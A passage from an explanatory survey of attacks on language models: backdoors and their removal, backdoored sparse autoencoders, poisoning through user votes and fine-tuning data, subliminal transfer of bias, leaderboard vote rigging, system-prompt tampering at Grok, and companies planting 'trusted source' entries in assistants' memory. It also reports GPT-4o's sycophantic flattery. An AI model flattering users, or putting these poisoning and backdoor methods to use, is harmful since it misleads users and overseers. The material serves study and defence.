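An owner who knows a backdoor's trigger can remove the backdoor fairly simply by training the model on texts in which the trigger appears and nothing unusual follows. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* whether this training also weakens backdoors the owner doesn't know about.

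The researchers worked with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each with its own three-word trigger. Two backdoors made the model switch language, two made its text positive or negative, two made it write in capitals or lower case, and two made it write a fixed sentence. They removed one backdoor at a time with 20 steps of training, in which 1% of the texts contained its trigger, and then tested the others. As a control, they trained the same models for 20 steps without any triggers, which didn't weaken the backdoors.

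On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the switch to German also suppressed the switch to French, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. The effect seems to depend on the similarity of the internal changes that each removal requires. A model's owner might therefore plant some backdoors on purpose and then remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor as well.

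The fixed sentences were the exception, since removing other kinds of backdoor did little to them in any of the six models. On the Llama model, they still appeared almost every time. This is a serious gap, as many harmful behaviours may work more like a fixed sentence than a change of language. For example, the coding agent that uploaded a file of passwords had learned to issue one particular command. The backdoors also had much in common because the researchers had planted most of them in the same way. An attacker's backdoor might be less like the ones an owner plants for practice.

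### When the inspection tool is the problem

Some inspection tools, such as sparse autoencoders, are themselves trained models that people download. A sparse autoencoder's encoder translates a language model's activations into a longer list of features, most of which are zero at any time. People can often interpret these features. The decoder turns them back into activations. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to see what a model is representing, and can also insert one into the running model and adjust a feature to change the model's behaviour.

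*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a sparse autoencoder's decoder without changing the encoder or the language model. The encoder still produced the same features for any given activation, but the altered decoder turned those features into slightly different activations. When the language model's later layers processed these activations, the model added a line of the attacker's code to the programs it wrote. In one version, this happened only when the prompt contained a cue such as a particular year.

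The attack worked on three language models, though its success varied with the model and the layer. Several standard measures of the autoencoder's quality changed only slightly. The language model itself had not changed, so its hash or signature would still have matched. The owner would need to check the autoencoder's origin separately and test the whole system with it inserted. An autoencoder that only reads activations, and never passes its reconstruction back to the model, can't change the model's output in this way.

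### What the undetectability proof covers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some backdoors, no efficient inspection method can exist. Their attacker is a supplier who trains a model for a client. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *D* gives almost the same results on clean and backdoored models:

|*P*(*D*(clean) = 1) − *P*(*D*(backdoored) = 1)| is negligible

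Here *D* = 1 means the test raises an alarm. "Efficient" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of that size. An efficient test that flags 30% of the backdoored models would also flag almost exactly 30% of the clean ones.

Their first construction works for any classifier but hides the backdoor only from testers who are limited to submitting inputs and seeing the answers. The supplier adds a component that checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid digital signature, and changes the answer if so. To find such an input, the tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which most cryptographers believe. Someone who could read the model's weights might notice the added component.

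The second construction withstands even a tester who sees all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to particular two-layer networks. In one of these, the supplier chooses the first layer's weights at random and trains only the second. Each first-layer feature of an input *x* is

cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*))

where *g* and *b* are random. A dishonest supplier picks a secret direction *w* and chooses every *g* so that *g* · *w* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *w* to the input then shifts the angle by about half a turn, and since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, every feature changes sign. If two features were 0.6 and −0.2, with second-layer weights of 2 and 1, the score was 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1. After the change it is −1, and the classification flips.

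To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to notice that the weights *g* are not ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is as hard as a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. A similar proof for another two-layer network relies on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data. If either problem turned out to be easy, the corresponding proof would no longer show that the backdoor is hard to detect.

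Khilar notes that later researchers have extended such results to pre-trained image networks and to some deeper networks, in one case against a tester with unlimited computing power. All of these proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. Kaneko argues that an attacker who can only poison training data is in a weaker position, because if a model can learn a trigger from examples, a tester with the weights can reconstruct it. This limitation applies to someone who poisons web pages, but not to the supplier of a finished model, who can set the weights freely.

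## Skewing language models through user feedback, 2023 to 2026

Many chat assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some developers train on the votes. A dishonest user can therefore try to skew the model without access to its weights or pre-training data, much as spammers tried to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting their own mail as "not spam".

### How votes change a model

Preference tuning makes a language model more likely to give the kinds of answers people preferred. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model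 directly on the compared pairs.

A third method, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), needs only single answers marked good or bad, so it suits upvotes and downvotes. Let *r* be the logarithm of an answer's probability now divided by its probability before preference tuning began. With equal weight on both kinds of vote, the loss is

upvoted answer: 1 − *σ*(*β*(*r* − *z*))

downvoted answer: 1 − *σ*(*β*(*z* − *r*))

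The function *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, *z* estimates how far the model has moved from its starting point overall, and *β* controls how soon the loss levels off. With *β* at 0.1 and *z* at 0, doubling the probability of an upvoted answer raises *r* from 0 to 0.69 and lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.48. Doubling the probability of a downvoted answer would raise the loss to 0.52. Training therefore pushes the model toward upvoted answers and away from downvoted ones, and everyone who uses the model gets the new weights.

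Experiments since 2023 suggest that one user's votes may influence a language model even when combined with everyone else's. They also suggest that votes may teach the model something new as well as change its style, such as the length or politeness of its answers, even though users can vote only on answers the model gives.

### Dishonest annotators

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attack by a dishonest annotator, one of the people who write prompts and compare answers for a developer. The annotator writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to each and always marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The aim is a model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences and using it to train Llama 2 models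 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The table shows how often the 7B reward model gave the higher score to the answer that the original annotators had preferred.

| Share of data poisoned | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 conversations, was enough for the trigger to make the reward model prefer the harmful answer more often than not. The model's accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall, so a standard test would not reveal the attack.

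The final language model was much harder to corrupt. The attacker can't choose or label the answers during reinforcement learning, so the language model has to produce harmful answers by itself before the corrupted reward model can reward them. At both model sizes, the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations, for the backdoor to appear. The attack worked at 3% only if the developer went through the prompts twice or the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder. The murder backdoor had limited effect on other harmful topics.

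Rando and Tramèr thought 5% would probably be impractical for an attacker. They also assumed that the developer didn't check the labels and reused the annotators' prompts, including the triggers, for reinforcement learning. But they warned that bad labels could become harder to filter out if developers automatically trained on feedback from millions of untrusted users.

### Teaching a false claim with prompts and votes

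Hilel and colleagues studied skewing through user feedback in *LLM Hypnosis*, first posted in July 2025 and since revised. Their attacker has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and vote on the answers. To teach the model a false claim, the attacker must first get the model to state it.

The attacker's prompt supplies a true answer and a false one, and tells the model to pick one at random. The attacker upvotes the false answer when it appears, or downvotes the true one. A simplified calculation shows why a random choice gives the votes most effect. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability *p*. An upvote raises the logarithm of that probability, and the resulting push towards the false answer is proportional to 1 − *p*. The attacker gets to cast this vote a share *p* of the time, so the average push per attempt is proportional to

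*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. The attacker hardly ever sees the false answer at 1%, while at 99% the model is already almost certain to give it, so training on the vote changes little. In tests, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, close to the ideal 50%. The open models Qwen and Zephyr, each with 7 billion parameters, gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

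The researchers then trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback. They tested it without the attacker's prompt by asking about an invented animal and making it choose between a false description and a statement that no such animal exists. It chose the false description 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. The rate rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included the question about the animal, probably because training then linked that question to the false answer. Zephyr's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

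For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. It started high because the model was small and often accepted plausible headlines before any attack. Even when the researchers mixed only 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. They concluded that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, much as Souly and colleagues found for 250 documents in pre-training. Ordinary feedback rarely concerns the attacker's claim, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poisoned examples.

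Rando and Tramèr had reached the opposite conclusion after finding that two passes through data with 3% poison worked less well than one pass with 5%. The two attacks may differ because ordinary safety feedback directly counteracts harmful answers, whereas hardly anyone votes on answers about an invented animal.

Hilel and colleagues also used votes to make the model write insecure code. The code skipped the check of a website's security certificate, which could let someone on the network intercept the data. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, the model skipped the check in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks.

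### Where the attack was weak

Most of the other high rates come from questions with two possible answers, where random guessing would give the false answer half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% therefore means the model went from rarely choosing the false answer to choosing it about as often as chance.

Answers to open-ended questions were much harder to influence. When asked such questions about the invented facts or the false news, models trained on 1,000 to 5,000 examples answered from what they had learned before, even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16% of the answers about invented facts showed the attacker's influence. Insecure code was probably easier to induce because the model could already write it, and the votes only had to make it more common.

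The attack also had much less effect when the researchers replaced KTO with DPO. They report 11% for two-choice questions, compared with 65% under KTO, and 5% for open-ended answers. They don't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase. They nevertheless describe the effects as comparable to those of KTO.

The researchers simulated the feedback, using a program to assemble the prompts, answers and votes, and trained a small open model with a LoRA adapter. They could not test the safeguards of a commercial service, which might filter its feedback or use only part of it. If a developer trained on a random 1% of all votes, an attacker would have to cast about 10,000 votes to get 100 into the training data.

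### How honest votes made ChatGPT more flattering

The clearest public example of user votes changing a deployed model was an accident. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

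OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, such as to ChatGPT's memory of its users, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their votes probably made the problem worse.

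OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so if honest votes favour flattery, the trials will tend to favour a flattering model too.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much of the change in behaviour came from the votes. The episode shows that votes can help shift the behaviour of a large commercial model. But the shift was broad and came from the preferences of many people, so it is much weaker evidence that a few dishonest users could plant a particular claim.

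### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Votes also determine the rankings on some public leaderboards. Rigging a leaderboard doesn't change any model, but it can mislead people who use the rankings to choose one. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard of this kind, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and updates the ratings. If two models have ratings *Qᵢ* and *Qⱼ*, the expected chance that the first wins is

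1 / (1 + exp(−(*Qᵢ* − *Qⱼ*)/*s*))

where *s* sets the scale. The site chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes together.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by a team from Google and four universities, showed that hiding models' names gives little protection. For most models tested, a simple classifier based on word counts could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from that model. The team then used about 1.7 million real votes to simulate an attacker who voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two being compared.

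| Model | Change in rank | Rigged votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needed so many prompts because the site picks from more than a hundred models, so the target seldom appears. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to also use contests that don't include the target. If the target is ranked just below model B, a vote against B in a contest with model C lowers B's rating, and the target may overtake B.

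Under idealised conditions, 20,000 rigged votes of this kind raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four places for an attacker who voted only on the target. The method still raised the target by five or six places when the target never appeared. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gain was about five places for an attacker who had the full voting history and three for one who had only the public ratings.

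Both teams warned Chatbot Arena in 2024 and ran their attacks only in simulation. In the Google team's paper, the site's operators said they knew of no real attempts to manipulate its rankings. A model's developer could rig the rankings most easily, because it could recognise the model's answers from its logs or a hidden watermark.

### Which controls researchers have tested

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users when the Google team published its study, and it was adding CAPTCHAs and logins. Such measures make an attack more expensive. The team calculated the cost as

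(accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × cost per action) + cost of the classifier

With no defences, only the last term matters, and the team estimated it at $440. The team suggested that the site could ignore prompts that had been used before or give them less weight. This would add about $2.20 per prompt, because the attacker would have to train a new classifier each time. If all 18,000 prompts in the first row of the table had to be new, that small gain in rank would cost almost $40,000.

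Tests for suspicious voting worked well only until the attacker adapted. The Google team compared each user's votes with those of ordinary users, which exposed attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but not those who voted in line with the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking could expose the second group too, but larger alterations made the ranking less useful to everyone else.

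Min and colleagues tried suspending users who repeated the same choice 100 times in a row, which removed 80% of the gain from a simple attack. An attacker can avoid this by varying the votes. Comparing users' votes with those of ordinary users worked at first against their own stronger attack. But when the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally, detection fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its gain. They also tried discarding votes for unlikely winners, but the attacker still gained six or seven places. This filter also discards honest votes, because if a model has a 70% chance of beating another, an honest user will prefer the weaker one about 30% of the time.

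Defences for preference tuning have had less realistic tests. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses an attacker who reverses some of the labels in a fixed DPO dataset, so that the worse answer counts as the better one. Yang, Xu and Lai's defence against this attack, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), removes the pairs whose reversal would do the most harm, without trying to identify the labels the attacker reversed.

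The analysis mainly covers simple models that describe each answer by a list of features. If *v* is the difference between the features of the two answers, reversing the label changes the training gradient by *βv*, whatever the model's current weights. The vector *v* = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and *v* = (0.06, 0.08) has length 0.1, so reversing the label of the first pair changes the gradient ten times as much. The owner removes the *K* pairs with the longest *v*, where *K* is the largest number of labels the attacker could have reversed. A gentler version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

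The owner has to guess *K*, and both versions lose useful information if nobody has attacked. Yang and colleagues used three public preference datasets, but their experiments beyond the simple models were preliminary and small. Their guarantees cover only reversed labels, while the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* also writes new prompts.

Developers don't need users' votes where software can check the answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and a fixed rule scores them. This leaves an attacker no preference labels to poison, although other researchers have attacked a version that collects answers from untrusted computers. A fixed rule can't judge whether advice is tactful, so developers are likely to keep using human judgements for many purposes.

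Other controls have only been proposed for language models. Rando and Tramèr suggested having one annotator write the prompt and another judge the answers. A chat service could apply the same idea by ignoring votes on answers that the voter's own prompt dictated, which would target the method in *LLM Hypnosis*. Capping each account's votes would help less, because an attacker can spread the votes over several accounts, as attackers can with spam filters.

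A service could also give more weight to users with a good record. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) develops such a method for a system in which people rate notes written by other users. It warns that an attacker could rate honestly for a while to build a reputation and then exploit it on a few targets. A coordinated group could also shift the consensus that the system uses to measure everyone's reputation.

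After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and could block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users in a trial liked the model. Such tests measure broad changes and would probably miss a false claim about one company.

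## Bias planted in chatbots and assistants, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot's answers depend on its weights, its system prompt, the web pages it looks up and, in many assistants, stored notes about the user. Someone can slant the answers through any of these. The route affects how many people get slanted answers and how the owner can find and remove the bias.

### Fine-tuning data that slants one topic

The spinned models of 2021 slanted their text whenever a chosen name appeared, but the attacker had to control how they were trained. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, got a similar result just by adding examples to the data that a developer used for fine-tuning. The attacker picks a topic and an instruction, such as describing Joe Biden negatively. The finished model should then behave as if every user who raised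 the topic had also typed the instruction:

*M*(*x*) = the response to *x* and *p* together, if *x* concerns the chosen topic

*M*(*x*) = the response to *x* alone, otherwise

Here *x* is the user's request, *M*(*x*) is the model's answer and *p* is the attacker's instruction, called the virtual prompt. Training builds the effect of *p* into the model's weights, so the attack, unlike ordinary prompt injection, needs no hostile text in the model's input.

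To make the poisoned examples, the researchers had ChatGPT write questions about the topic. They added the instruction to each question and had another OpenAI model answer it. They then deleted the instruction, which left an ordinary question with a slanted answer. They put 520 of these pairs into the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, which poisoned 1% of the data. The table shows how often the model's answers about each topic were negative.

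| Topic | Clean model | Clean model, given the instruction openly | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% |

The poisoning worked better than openly giving the clean model the instruction, probably because Alpaca was poor at following instructions and the poisoned answers came from a more capable model. Yan and colleagues suggest abortion was the hardest topic to slant because the model had already seen so much text about it. If so, a new product would be easier to slant because less has been written about it.

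Even with only 26 poisoned examples, 26% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 52, 40% were. Using more than 520 added little, since some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave no room for a slant. The attack hardly changed the quality of answers to general requests and had little effect on answers about similar topics.

The slanted answers were worse, however. GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers about Biden 5.3 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the clean model. Yan and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT rate every training example and discarded those with low ratings. This brought the rate of negative answers about Biden and OpenAI roughly back to normal. Filtering worked less well for abortion and for a model trained to praise Biden, perhaps because a flattering answer can still look like a good one. Asking for unbiased answers in each prompt had almost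 no effect on Alpaca. On a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, but the rate for a clean model was only 0.5%.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

Rating the examples can only help if something is visibly wrong with them. Developers now often train a "student" model on text written by a "teacher" model, and in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that such text can pass on a preference without mentioning it. They told a teacher that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers. The student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. It worked when the teacher and student came from the same pre-trained model.

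*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises later research on the cause of subliminal learning. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher model's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. To reproduce those numbers, the student model learns a similar shift. Because the student has the same base model as the teacher, the shift also changes what it writes about animals. A student with a different base model might learn the same numbers in a way unrelated to owls.

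Most of the effect comes from a few divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different preferences would write different things. If most teachers would continue a list with 654 but the owl-loving one writes 651, that number carries some of the preference. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly prevents the transfer, but the developer has to know which preference to look for in order to find them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out this limitation in several proposed defences.

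Gisler and colleagues tested whether a model could also pass on a preference through ordinary sentences. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences about other subjects. One language model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a second checked the result. A student model trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often, and eagles 11 points more often, than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effect was small or absent for three other animals. The preference passed on about as strongly when the sentences insulted the animal. A student trained on paraphrases of claims that dolphins are vicious still chose dolphins 18 points more often.

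In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) passed on social prejudices in much the same way as the harmless preference for dolphins. They first fine-tuned a teacher model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, which weakened its safeguards. They then gave it a system prompt that stated a stereotype as fact, for example that Muslims are dangerous, and had it write stories and code. Filters removed every example that mentioned the stereotyped group, even indirectly.

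The researchers tested the students on questions that lack the information needed for an answer, such as who probably planted a bomb. The right answer is always "unknown", and the bias score is

tendency to pick the stereotyped group × (1 − accuracy) × 100

A model with a tendency of 0.5 and an accuracy of 60% would score 20. After training on the stories, the average score rose by 25 points for a Llama model, 20 for Mistral and 16 for OLMo, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These increases are based on the highest scores reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the attack's effect. Training on code had a smaller effect and training on maths problems had almost none, probably because they leave the teacher less choice in what to write.

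The attack's effect depended heavily on which teacher model wrote the stories. When a model with intact safeguards wrote them, the students became slightly less biased. Stories from a model of the same family raised Mistral's score by 19 points, compared with 7 for stories from Llama. OLMo's score rose by 14 points with its own family's stories and fell by 3 with Llama's. The attack mostly strengthened existing prejudices. In one test, the share of Llama's answers that presented poor people as lazy rose by 62 points, but training it to present them as diligent shifted its answers by only 5 points.

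Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is reliable enough to be a practical means of attack. In their tests on small open models, it appeared when they trained a LoRA adapter but not when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, the rate was 50% when the system prompt was the same in training and testing, but 13% when they removed the prompt for the test. These tests covered simple preferences, such as favourite animals, and LoRA is a common way to customise models, so the results don't rule out harm. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose whether that service uses LoRA.

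A filter that reads examples one at a time can't be expected to catch this kind of bias, but statistics for the whole dataset may help. Cho and colleagues measured how much more probable each example became when they gave the model a suspected stereotype as its system prompt. They flagged a dataset if the average rise was more than three standard deviations above the average for 20 neutral sentences of the same form. Khilar compared tokens in a similar way. The method flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets about religion but only one of six about gender. The tester must guess the stereotype and have a suitable model for the comparison.

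Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly for unwanted preferences. A developer could also choose data from a model with a different base, but this is only a partial defence. Training on stories written by Llama still raised Mistral's score for prejudice against Muslims by 23 points.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

A change to the system prompt takes effect immediately. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that Grok then made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours, even in reply to unrelated questions.

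In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. Neowin noted that xAI didn't name the person responsible, but the company said that person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The edit was therefore deliberate, although xAI didn't explain the motive in its statement.

xAI announced three remedies, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. A team would also watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

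Publishing the prompt helps outsiders notice a slanted sentence that the company has approved. It is less useful against an unauthorised edit, because readers can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. As a stricter control, the service could compute the prompt's hash each time it loads the prompt and refuse any version that a second person hasn't approved. Reviewers should also test new prompts, since a sentence's effect can be hard to predict from reading it. xAI had already blamed another unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The Decoder (2025) also reported that xAI reversed prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses.

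### The dispute over the Pravda network

Text that outsiders publish online can reach a chatbot through its training data or through a web search it runs while answering a question.

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit of ten leading chatbots that covered 15 false stories. They reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of their answers and gave no clear verdict in 18%. Sadeghi and Blachez also wrote that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, a figure Axios credits to the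 American Sunlight Project in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those cited it to support a false claim.

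The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard and wrote three about well-known claims and five about obscure ones. None of the 34 citations of Pravda came in response to the questions about well-known claims. They all came in response to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones, where the chatbots had few reliable sources to find. The researchers call such gaps "data voids" and think they explain the results better than deliberate manipulation. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules. With 15 stories in one study and 13 questions in the other, neither rate shows how often ordinary users see these claims.

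The two explanations are also compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids whether or not it aims at them. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule out a campaign aimed at particular gaps, though they think Pravda copies too indiscriminately for that. Lawfare argues that both happen. The citations show that chatbots sometimes found Pravda's pages through web search, but neither study establishes that the network changed any model's weights.

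The natural control for web text is to check sources before the chatbot uses them. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the false claim, only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about ten presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". A search tool could compare each address with a list of known disinformation sites, then drop the page or attach a warning. The list would need constant updating and would miss unlisted sites that had copied the claim. A bank's assistant could instead read only from approved sites, but this would be too restrictive for a general chatbot.

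### Companies that write themselves into an assistant's memory

Many assistants save facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported that some companies try to add themselves to this memory, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. The companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

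Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses sold security products. Free tools for making the buttons, advertised as a way to promote websites, probably helped the practice spread.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a biased assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its Copilot assistant.

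A false memory affects only one user's assistant, and that user can often remove it. Copilot users can view their saved memories, delete individual ones or turn the feature off. But users have to think to check, and an entry that names a company as a trusted source may look like something they once said. An assistant could make such entries easier to spot by recording where each one came from, and could ask the user before saving anything from a link. Microsoft recommends that security teams search their organisation's email for links that open an assistant with words like "remember" in the request.

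### DeepSeek-R1 and the question of intent

The companies behind the buttons clearly wanted to influence recommendations, but intent is much harder to establish when the only evidence is a model's behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, wrote less secure code when the system prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive.

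CrowdStrike, a US security company, gave the model 50 programming tasks. It combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt, which named different kinds of customer, places and groups, and ran every combination five times. Another language model judged the security of the code, and its verdicts matched a human expert's 91% of the time on a sample of 85 answers. Serious flaws appeared in 19% of the programs without any added words, and in 27.2% when the prompt described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this a rise of almost 50% in relative terms, and the absolute difference is about 8 percentage points.

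Chance may account for some of the differences. Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs. If the true rate were 19% for two versions, their results would still differ by 7 points or more about one time in twenty. With 120 versions compared with the baseline, roughly six might differ that much by chance. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant results for several sensitive subjects, including Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet, which are harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons. It also published the rival models' results only for prompts without the added words, so Lawfare could only assume that the rivals did less badly on prompts with them.

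CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It offers another possible explanation, which it did not test. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, which could then have affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment, and have seen it in models they trained on a narrow set of bad examples.

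The model's refusals are stronger evidence of political training. It declined to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, so a filter in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the refusals. But even if the model was trained to refuse certain requests, that would not show it was trained to sabotage them.

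### Testing with prompts that differ in one name

An owner can measure a bias without knowing the intent behind it or where it entered. In a paired-prompt test, the owner asks the same question twice and changes only one name. The Tibet figure doesn't come from a strict pair. The baseline prompt mentioned neither Tibet nor an industrial control system, so the industrial setting could explain some of the difference. A strict comparison would use an industrial control system in both prompts and change only the place.

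Suppose a tester runs 200 such pairs. In 150 of them, the two programs are either both secure or both insecure, and these pairs reveal nothing about the name. In 35 pairs only the Tibet version is insecure, and in 15 only the other version is. If the name made no difference, the 50 uneven pairs should split about equally. A standard test, with *b* and *c* as the two counts, is

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

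Here *z* is 20 / √50, or about 2.8. Chance alone would produce a value above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time, so the name probably matters. A tester who tries many names needs a higher threshold.

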